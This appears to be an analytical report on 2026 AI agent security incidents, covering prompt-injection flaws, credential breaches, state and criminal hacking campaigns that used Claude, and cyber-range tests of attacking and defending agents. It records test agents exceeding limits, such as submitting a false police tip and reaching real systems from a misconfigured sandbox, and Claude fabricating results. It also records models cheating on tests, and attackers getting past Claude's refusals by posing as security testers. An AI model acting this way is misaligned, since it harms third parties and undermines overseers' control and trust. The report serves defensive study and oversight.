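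Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This doesn't seem to explain the police tip, where nothing was blocking the agent. Its task was to carry out plausible actions on web pages, which could include filling in a form. The test should have used copies of the websites or required a person to approve any submission to a real site.

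Four earlier incidents were more serious because Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the open internet.

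The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5, though the institute had turned on internet access deliberately. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

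The 21% rate of misbehavior isn't a good estimate for ordinary work, such as a manufacturer's invoice agent, because the tested models were trying to break into computers and the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. But in ordinary work, too, telling an agent about a limit doesn't enforce it. Telling Claude that it had no internet access didn't disconnect it, just as telling Replit's agent to change nothing didn't remove its permission to delete. A company has to set such limits in the network or the database, and then check that they work.

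Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Stan reported that the company has also turned off live internet access for its internal tests. Turning off access is more dependable than the classifier because it doesn't require detecting a problem first.

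### The cases compared

The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each incident happened, since nobody has rerun these cases with the control in place.

| Case | Entry point | Authority held | Effect | How it came to light | Control that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flaws** | | | | | |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An outsider's email | Reading an employee's emails and files | Data could leak; Microsoft reports no theft | Aim Labs' research | Blocking unapproved outside addresses |
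| Coding agents in pipelines, 2026 | A public bug report | Pipeline credentials, in some cases with write access | Commands could run and tokens could leak | Novee's research | No secrets and read-only access for jobs strangers can start |
| **Breaches** | | | | | |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's development platform | Tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts and some email | Bulk data theft; over 700 organisations potentially affected | Announced by Salesloft and Google's investigators | Narrower tokens and limits on exports |
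| Amazon Q, 2025 | An access token with excessive permissions | The developer's files and cloud resources | Tampered release; the malicious text didn't run | Reports from outside researchers | A narrower token and review of each release |
| hackerbot-claw, 2026 | Badly configured workflows | Pipeline tokens | Stolen tokens; Trivy's repository taken over | StepSecurity's investigation | No secrets and read-only access for jobs strangers can start |
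| **No attacker** | | | | | |
| Replit, 2025 | An ordinary coding job | Write access to a live database | Database deleted, later recovered | The user noticed | A separate test database |
| Police tip, 2026 | A randomly selected web page | Submitting forms on live websites | False tip, marked as spam | Anthropic told the police | Copies of websites, or approval before submission |
| Claude hacking tests, 2026 | A wrongly configured test environment | Open internet access | Unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents | Anthropic's searches of its records | Blocking outbound traffic |

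In every row, the proposed control limits what the agent or its credentials can do, and would work whether or not the model behaved well. This pattern partly reflects which cases have become public. An outsider would find much less evidence if a planted email persuaded an agent to approve a false invoice.

### Measurements of live systems

Individual cases can't show how common a problem is. To measure that, researchers have to search a large set of web pages, servers or logs and record how many they examined.

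In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to give favourable assessments. This was indirect prompt injection, although the aim was a good review rather than money or passwords. Finding the text doesn't show whether any reviewing system obeyed it, and a search for criminals' injections would have the same limitation.

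Scans of exposed services have a similar limitation. Also in July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. Some of these servers may have offered only public information, in which case the exposure did no harm. The count is also out of date because companies have adopted agents so quickly since then.

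Anthropic has published the largest search of agents' own records. After finding the fourth hacking incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that this flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

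The rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, is a poor guide to a company's risk. Many of the transcripts came from agents without internet access, which couldn't have broken into anything. The rate among agents with access must be higher, and it can be far higher when such a model is told to hack, as in the UK institute's 9 in 43. The search also compared cases only with the four most serious ones. Anthropic reported the police tip and the other, milder cases a month later.

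Neither figure describes agents that read suppliers' emails in an ordinary company. To produce such a figure, a vendor with many business customers would have to count the injections that reached its agents and the ones that worked. Vendors can detect some of the injections that reach their agents, but it is hard to establish how many worked, even for a single agent.

### Why published cases give a distorted picture

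Researchers have good reasons to publish the flaws they find, since a vendor may pay them a reward and a conference may let them present their work. They also know exactly what happened because they carried out the attacks themselves. Their reports are therefore the most detailed evidence about injection, and probably lead readers to overestimate how often it happens outside research.

Vendors don't always publicise the flaws they fix. According to VibeCodeHQ, a researcher named Guan reported injection flaws in coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic paid a reward, GitHub paid one after first dismissing the report, and Google resolved the problem in its product. None of the three published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Software that scans a company's systems for known flaws relies on those numbers,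 so a customer running an old version could remain vulnerable without any warning.

Companies that suffer a breach have even less reason to talk about it. The Drift theft became public partly because one supplier's problem affected hundreds of customers, whom Google, Salesforce and Salesloft had to notify. If an injected email cost the manufacturer $4,200, it might simply absorb the loss. According to Stan, US officials said after Anthropic's October report that AI companies must notify anyone affected by security incidents involving their models. As described, this applies to companies that make the models and would not cover a manufacturer that uses one.

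The victim may also not know about the incident. Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their website's records for more than 11 weeks and looked for it only after Anthropic called. In the Drift case, investigators could at least recognise the thieves' requests. Larsen and colleagues published the network addresses and software names the thieves had used, so that other companies could search their logs for the same ones. The thieves had deleted records of their queries, but the underlying logs survived.

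A hijacked agent's requests look like its normal work, so they don't reveal the hijacking. To trace it to an email, an investigator would need to see everything the agent had read before it acted, including its own saved notes.

Complete records may not be enough to find every incident. Anthropic keeps full transcripts of its tests. It first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 of them, but the search missed a set that turned out to involve internet access. The company noticed these transcripts in August, while preparing files for the outside evaluator METR, and found an incident from January. Few of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept such records.

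The shortage of confirmed thefts by prompt injection is therefore only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. It is better evidence that large thefts are infrequent, since a company would eventually notice that $200,000 was missing and try to find out why. Smaller losses may go unnoticed. To investigate them, the manufacturer would have to store each payment request, and the emails and notes behind it, somewhere the agent can't change them.

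## Recorded intrusions carried out with AI agents

Criminals and spies who attack with their own agents can leave evidence in the victim's logs and with the developer of the model they used. In the logs, a login with a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or an agent makes it, but the developer may have a record of what the attackers asked for and what the model did. AI developers have therefore published some of the most detailed accounts of these intrusions, although they also sell the models that the attackers used.

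### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' computer systems. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group and named it GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI.) Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

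Although the attackers operated the agent themselves, they still had to deceive its model, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. They pretended to be security staff testing a client's defences, and their software gave Claude the work in pieces that looked harmless. Claude and its operators divided the work roughly like this:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
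| Preparation | Very little | Built the software that ran the campaign and chose the targets |
| Scouting | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Break-in | Found weaknesses, tested them and carried out the attack | Approved the attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of the credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
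| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Records | Documented each step | Apparently handed the access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work (the individual steps of each attack) and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It doesn't explain how it measured either share. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, getting in and exploring the network, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database theft and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If longer jobs had longer reviews, people supplied about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. But people decided whether to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and what to steal.

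Anthropic also cites the pace of the operation, which reached several requests per second. Nobody can type that fast, so software must have issued the requests. But an ordinary script can work just as quickly, so the pace doesn't show how autonomously the model operated.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

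### The dispute over how autonomous it was

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that let other organisations check their systems for the same intruder. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied that the company had shared them privately, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. That helps Anthropic's partners, but everyone else still cannot check the account. Google's investigators, by contrast, had published the traces they found in the Drift theft a few months earlier.

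Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had intervened, how reliable Claude's results were, and which tasks it had sped up compared with standard tools. Anthropic's report gives little detail on these points.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant that AI companies exaggerate dangers to get rules that favour them. Anthropic does have an interest in making its model look powerful, but the report was also embarrassing, since it showed that spies had got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude had given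 them false results.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could, and asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. He seems to have misread the 90% figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. The attackers got into only a handful of about 30 targets.

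Klein agreed with the critics that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that Claude waited for a person's review before moving from scouting to the next step. Klein called that software the hardest part of the system. Klein also estimated that the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. This suggests a large saving in labour, though Anthropic had no comparable campaign without AI to measure it against.

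Academics also disagreed about how to describe the operation. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called it a "hybrid model" and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, found the individual attacks trivial but worried about how much of the coordination the AI had handled. These views are compatible, because Claude could have run most of the steps while people made the choices that determined what the campaign achieved.

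Klein based the attribution to China partly on the choice of targets and on similarities to earlier Chinese operations. The attackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and stopped work on a Chinese holiday. Klein withheld other evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country doesn't support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

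MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue now lists the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. MITRE relies on the same single source for every technique in the entry, so the listing doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account. Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly verified the 80% to 90% figure. But reports of other attacks have weakened one argument sceptics made in 2025, that agents couldn't carry out a multi-step attack without human help.

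### A Russian espionage group

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. One case concerns GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic also notes that public reports link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 was mainly interested in Ukraine's government and military, and in companies that supply military drones.

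GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. Claude researched targets, set up websites and phishing emails, ran commands inside victims' networks, and collected and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files. The people mainly refined the agents' instructions, but Anthropic says a person still chose each target.

The group also automated the maintenance of its malware. Agents monitored whether security products could detect it and, if any could, changed and retested it until none did. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces attackers to spend time and money on new ones. If software can rebuild the tools automatically, attackers need to spend much less of both. Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory", and it doesn't report how often the rebuilt malware escaped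 detection on victims' computers. A company could still notice what an intruder does after getting in, such as copying an entire mailbox.

Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, but this number includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or scouting. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes them all as "hit". In the confirmed thefts, the group took email from at least eight organisations and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

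This case has better outside support than GTG-1002. The group broke into at least three suppliers of hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise this time, which other companies can check against their own logs. These help confirm the break-ins, but they are much weaker evidence of how much work Claude did, because a victim's logs rarely show how the attacker reached a decision.

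### Data thieves who used their victims' AI accounts

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several sets of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Mostly without particular victims in mind, they collected stolen or exposed credentials in bulk, checked which ones worked, and then used agents to find out what each one could reach. One operator automatically downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left inside.

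In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. This time is more informative than many of the speed claims at RSAC because it has a clear start and end. But it comes from one case in a report on notable cases, and Anthropic gives no comparable time for the same criminals without AI.

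A three-hour takeover would still be a problem for the manufacturer if its security staff check alerts only in the morning. An attacker who stole a token at six in the evening could control the company's cloud systems by nine and copy data all night. Automatic alerts would help, and so would a token that can't be used to gain wider permissions, since that limit applies however fast the attacker works.

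Another affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' accounts. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. The operators often gave an agent a broad goal, such as finding out what a credential could access, without understanding the victim's systems. People handled the extortion, and in one case posted stolen data on a public website to pressure the victim into paying.

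Some of the reported effects are less certain. At an airline, the attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic doesn't say that they copied all the records. The criminals, who were demanding money and so had a reason to exaggerate, also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

The affiliates also stole their victims' AI keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model on the company's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they broke into. Criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to run their agents at the owner's expense. Using the key also helps hide them, because the AI developer's records link the activity to the key's owner. In every case, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers,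 not from Anthropic.

A company can therefore help attackers by protecting its own agent badly. If the manufacturer left the key for its invoice agent in a public code repository, a criminal could use the key to attack other companies, even if the agent had no access to anything valuable. Anthropic advises companies to protect these keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems. A spending limit and an alert for unusual use should also help, since an agent that handles a few hundred invoices a day would not need to make thousands of requests at night.

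A lone French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations in Europe and got into at least 14, then used the stolen data and records from earlier breaches to build a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement. This is the closest public match to the "unicorn threat actor" that Microsoft's Sherrod DeGrippo predicted at RSAC, though the activist may not have needed exceptional skill.

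### What other companies and governments reported in 2026

In February 2026, Google said it had not yet seen state groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. By May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that in September Google described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator. But Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. It also described a suspected Chinese group that tried to design one with Google's Gemini model and never got it working.

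Anthropic's report that same month placed GTG-50014 among operations that had run with minimal human input for hours or days. Anthropic and Google were probably using different thresholds, since Google was looking for attacks with no human involvement, and people in Anthropic's cases still chose the targets, reviewed the results and tried to make money from them.

Two months later, Google reported an attack that it believes was the first to run from start to finish without a person taking part. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that analyzed newly published software fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then exploited those flaws automatically. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

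Google inferred the attackers' language from Russian comments in their code and didn't name a group or state. One file contained instructions on where to enter AI keys, so a person evidently had to set up the system. "Fully automated" therefore describes only the intrusion. The system still had more autonomy than the one in GTG-1002, where a person had to approve the main steps.

Google's "first" also applies only to attacks by criminals and spies. OpenAI's test agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them to. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face alerted the police before it knew whose agents they were.

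The attackers Google described used automated tools that were fast but left plenty of traces. AI-written attacks were also often useless. After software makers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days, but most didn't work and AI had probably written them. False claims of success had caused similar trouble for GTG-1002 a year earlier.

Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew about them. The monthly average was 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. The increase fits the view that AI is helping attackers find flaws, but the count doesn't show how they found them. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published the same day as the November findings, used them to promote a defence product based on Gemini.

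Other reports also describe a mixture of automation and manual work. The Chinese-speaking attacker whom Unit 42 studied had an agent that could start attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a November report for Unit 42, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) described further campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, who already know how to detect many standard tools.

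Switzerland has also identified its first five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Switzerland's confirmation is more credible than a security vendor's would be, because it has no product to sell. But four out of five is a poor estimate of how often these attacks succeed, because organisations have more reason to investigate and report a break-in than a failed attempt.

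By 17 November 2026, the online tally *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 published cases dating back to January 2023. AI assisted a person in 197 cases (68%), worked semi-autonomously in 67 (23%) and ran the attack on its own in 25 (9%). The two more autonomous groups made up 13 of 80 cases (16%) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026. Only 57 of the 289 cases were covered by two or more independent publishers. The compilers warn that their numbers reflect what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened.

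### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also studied a much larger group of attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to ATT&CK techniques and records 13,873 observations. The researchers included only some of the banned accounts, choosing those with enough detail to identify the techniques.

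Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the person appears, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could have done. Many traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Someone with clear criminal intent who has used Claude to build working malware, but has no known victim, might score 30, 25 and 0 on the three parts. Adding these gives 55, while multiplying them would give 0. Guru and colleagues wanted such cases to remain visible. The drawback is that a worrying account can score high even if its owner's attacks are unlikely to succeed.

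The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this to attackers asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even without a change in attackers' behaviour.

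People's requests changed modestly. Attempts to list the accounts in a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Such shifts can still move many accounts from low to medium risk if their scores were already close to the boundary. The study also claims that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected sample can't show that.

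Most of the account holders used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% sought help with malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may explain part of that difference, because someone already inside a victim's network can do more harm and should score higher for impact.

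Most of the accounts (80%) had misused Claude Code, a coding agent. But a criminal can have a coding agent write malware and then carry out the whole attack by hand. Counting every attacker who uses AI agents would therefore greatly overstate how many let agents run their intrusions.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its software let Claude link the techniques together and choose the next step. ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of coordination, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

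Verizon's 2026 data breach report includes some of these results, but they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the trend. Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the same account data and also did the selection and scoring.

### Why the cases look more autonomous than the accounts

Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report describes six hacking groups. Even if only 6.5% of attackers use AI to move through a network, the 54 such accounts in the study would provide more than enough cases for a report like this. A reader who saw only the six cases could easily conclude that most attackers now work this way.

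The 832 accounts probably also represent more advanced misuse than is typical. Someone who worked with Claude for weeks would have given the researchers far more detail to match to ATT&CK than someone who asked for one phishing email and then left.

Autonomous attacks may also be easier for an AI developer to detect, because they produce so many requests. Anthropic says the sustained activity of GTG-1002 eventually triggered its detection systems. An intruder who asks for help with a single script and does everything else by hand would be much harder to detect.

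An AI developer can also overestimate its model's share of a campaign, because it sees what the attackers did through the model but may not see the phone calls they made, the commands they typed themselves or the months they spent building their software. Klein's account of how much human work went into GTG-1002 helps correct this, but Anthropic rarely provides this much detail about what happened outside Claude.

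Timing could also explain some of the difference. The account study ended in March 2026, while the September report covers cases up to August, including the activist's campaign that spring. If attackers were quickly giving agents more to do, a later study would find more than 6.5% using AI for lateral movement. The figure is therefore more useful as a starting point than as an estimate for the end of 2026.

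Published reports could also miss some of the most autonomous attacks. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free and run it without a commercial developer seeing the requests. Google suspects that a Chinese group has been running such models inside its victims' cloud systems. Without a developer's records, investigators would have to work from the victim's logs and whatever the attackers left behind.

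## Controlled tests of attacking and defending agents

After a real intrusion, investigators have to work out from incomplete records how much an agent did and how much a person did. In a controlled test, researchers set the agent's goal, leave it to work alone and record every step. Many of these tests use a cyber range, a simulated company network with computers, accounts and protected data. The agent has to plan an attack, carry out a long series of steps and recover when one fails.

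### What a score on a cyber range means

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company. Attackers must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish. But completing 22 of 32 steps doesn't mean doing two-thirds of the harm, because an attacker might get nothing valuable until the last step, or might steal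 something important on the way.

Scores also depend on the token budget and the harness. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished the break-in when the consultancy tested the models on a live network, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. A low score with a basic harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. High scores need checking too, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

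In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that the April version couldn't complete, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement.

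Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The agent started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access.

AISI's shorter tests were also becoming too easy. In February it had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use them to find the model's limits.

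### The December result

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weak route. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised the range without human help.

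| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The agents received a goal and administrative control of the research division's systems, but no advice on how to reach the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. Some coverage, such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

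Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove perfect reliability. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would get the same result about once in 20 such tests. Sol's failures aren't conclusive either, because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started with a foothold. Automated security software was running, but no person or agent was watching for alerts and responding to them. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

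The test network was small, with no cloud services, real employees or leftover old systems. A real company's network usually has all three, which give an attacker more ways in but also more to search through.

### What follows for a real company

A company should now assume that good design and automated protection may not stop an attacker who already has a foothold if nobody is watching. A run of median length could be completed over a weekend. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 100 companies for $16,800, not counting the cost of gaining the footholds and obtaining such a model without its safeguards.

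A test without active defenders can still be realistic, because security teams can miss real intrusions. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reports on tests in which human specialists from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attacked two real organisations. They gained extensive control of both networks, and only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often security teams miss intrusions.

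The December result doesn't show how likely an agent is to get past a team that notices it. AISI didn't test whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network. Because of the setup error, AISI also can't say how often the models would have succeeded from outside. The next version of the range will test each starting point separately.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a second evaluator, Irregular, reports that the model completed 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of the most difficult, "Elite" ones in tests on real software and hardware. On a separate set of attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but a model that completes one cyber range every time can still fail often in other tests.

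An OpenAI account alone is also not enough to repeat the result, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on hacking requests and vets people who want broader access. But attackers have tricked models with safeguards before, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. They can also wait for open-weight models, which they can download, to catch up. In July, AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind on hacking ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. However, AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview.

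In AISI's view, the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest category for cyber risk. One way to meet OpenAI's definition is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The setup error weakens this evidence because it removed part of the target's defences.

### Agents that investigate attacks

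Security operations teams watch for alerts, investigate them and respond. More than 50 vendors at Black Hat 2026 were selling some form of automation for this work, and several had invented their own metrics, according to Futurum's *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap* (2026). Independent measurements are scarcer, partly because defence is hard to grade. A tester can check whether an attacking agent has obtained a protected file, but grading an investigation requires knowing everything the attacker did.

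At Black Hat 2026, Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen of the security company Dreadnode presented a test in which an automated attacker broke into a simulated network while ordinary software recorded what the attacker verifiably achieved. If the attacker claimed control of a system, the claim counted only if the software found evidence for it. An automated investigator then had to reconstruct the attack using only the network's logs and alerts. Its score depended on whether it identified the right signs of intrusion, supported its findings with evidence and put events in the right order.

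At first, the investigator ran out of room for log data, reasoned too slowly to keep up with the attack, and often stopped after finding one compromised account. Over six rounds, it received its scores and rewrote its own instructions and tools. The researchers could replay a recorded attack exactly, so they knew a higher score didn't come from an easier attack.

| Measure | Attacks used for improvement | Attacks held back |
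|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 55% → 75% | 54% → 72% |
| Order of events | 17% → 72% | 20% → 68% |
| Techniques identified | 42% → 58% | 25% → 62% |
| Signs of intrusion found | 65% → 73% | 45% → 65% |

The results on the held-back attacks matter most, because the investigator couldn't have improved by memorising them. But the investigator only recommended responses and couldn't carry them out, so a score of 75% doesn't mean it stopped three-quarters of attacks. The attacks also came from Dreadnode's own agent, and the logs had much less clutter than a working company's. In one demonstration, the system detected 91% of the attacker's actions, yet the investigator mistook two credential thefts for routine activity.

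Other tests suggest that agents are better at answering questions about a known attack than at noticing one. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents 75,000 to 135,000 log records at a time and asked them to find the exact times of malicious events, without hints. The attacks came from 106 recorded procedures. Leading models performed poorly, and the researchers judged them unready for real security operations.

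By contrast, a 2026 talk described by SANS explained how to raise AI investigators' scores from barely passing to over 96% on cloud investigations from BOTS, a contest in which people answer set questions about an attack. A question such as which account the attacker used already reveals that there was an attack. The speakers also found that models had been breaking their tests, so they had to work out which successes were genuine.

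The evidence on speed is stronger. SANS ran a competition for automated investigations and had practitioners check the reported times. In a demonstration at RSAC, one system fully investigated a compromised computer in 14 minutes, a job that would normally take an analyst a day. The system saves time only after someone has noticed the intrusion and started the investigation.

### AI-written patches

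In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password tested whether AI could repair the kind of flaws that let intruders in. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex flaws in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and made no mistaken changes to how the program worked.

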